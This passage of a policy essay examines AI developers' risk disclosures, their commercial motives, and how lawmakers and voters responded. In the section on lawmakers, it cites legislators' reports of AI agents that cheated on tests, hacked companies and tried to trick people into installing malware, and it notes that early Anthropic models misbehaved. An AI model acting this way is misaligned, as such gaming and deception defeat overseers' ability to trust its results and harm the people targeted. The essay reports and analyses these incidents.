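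Karpf makes a different complaint, about Amodei's proposals to slow AI development. Karpf thinks Amodei believes his own warnings, but says that everything he proposes would benefit Anthropic and that he was not worried enough to postpone the company's sale of shares. A sincere person can favor policies that suit his company without noticing the bias. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings and its support for regulation have brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules for its own benefit.

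A company's motive is a reason to check its claim, but doesn't make the claim false. Dismissing every warning that benefits its author would have meant dismissing the cryptography findings, which the NSA took seriously. Motive also suggests which disclosures deserve the most doubt. Anthropic gained from saying that its model was powerful, but gained little from admitting that early versions had misbehaved and that its own review had missed the worst problems.

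A developer could publish a hash of each private forecast and test plan, then reveal them all a year later. This could make it harder to disclose only the flattering ones, provided the developer had to reveal every one, including those that turned out badly.

### Effects on lawmakers and voters

Lawmakers in Congress and the states have responded mostly to what AI systems have done, and less to reports of what they can do. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws cited reports of agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and called these behaviors "a warning shot to us all."

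Semafor reports that a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety gained support in September after several security incidents. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, the researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. IAPP also reports that OpenAI was lobbying for a national framework. Because the incidents, warnings and lobbying overlapped, nobody can attribute the bill's progress to any one of them.

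Senators also heard directly from people who study AI developers. At a hearing on September 30, METR's president told them that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). At the same hearing, Kokotajlo forecast about a 50% chance that companies will automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Six weeks later his group published earlier dates, so legislators who relied on the testimony needed someone to send them the revision.

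Disclosures are harder to connect to public opinion. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. The rise came after the release of ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves. But in 2023 well-known researchers also signed public letters about the dangers of AI, so the surveys cannot separate the effects of the product and the warnings.

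A poll taken after the Mythos announcement would have the same weakness. To measure the effect of disclosure, a pollster could show a random half of respondents a short account of the model's test results, ask everyone the same questions about AI policy, and repeat the questions a month later to see whether any difference lasts. Election results are even harder to link to disclosures. The Democrats won the November midterms after months of news about AI, but voters were also judging the economy, the president and much else, so the result is not evidence that AI disclosures changed how anyone voted.
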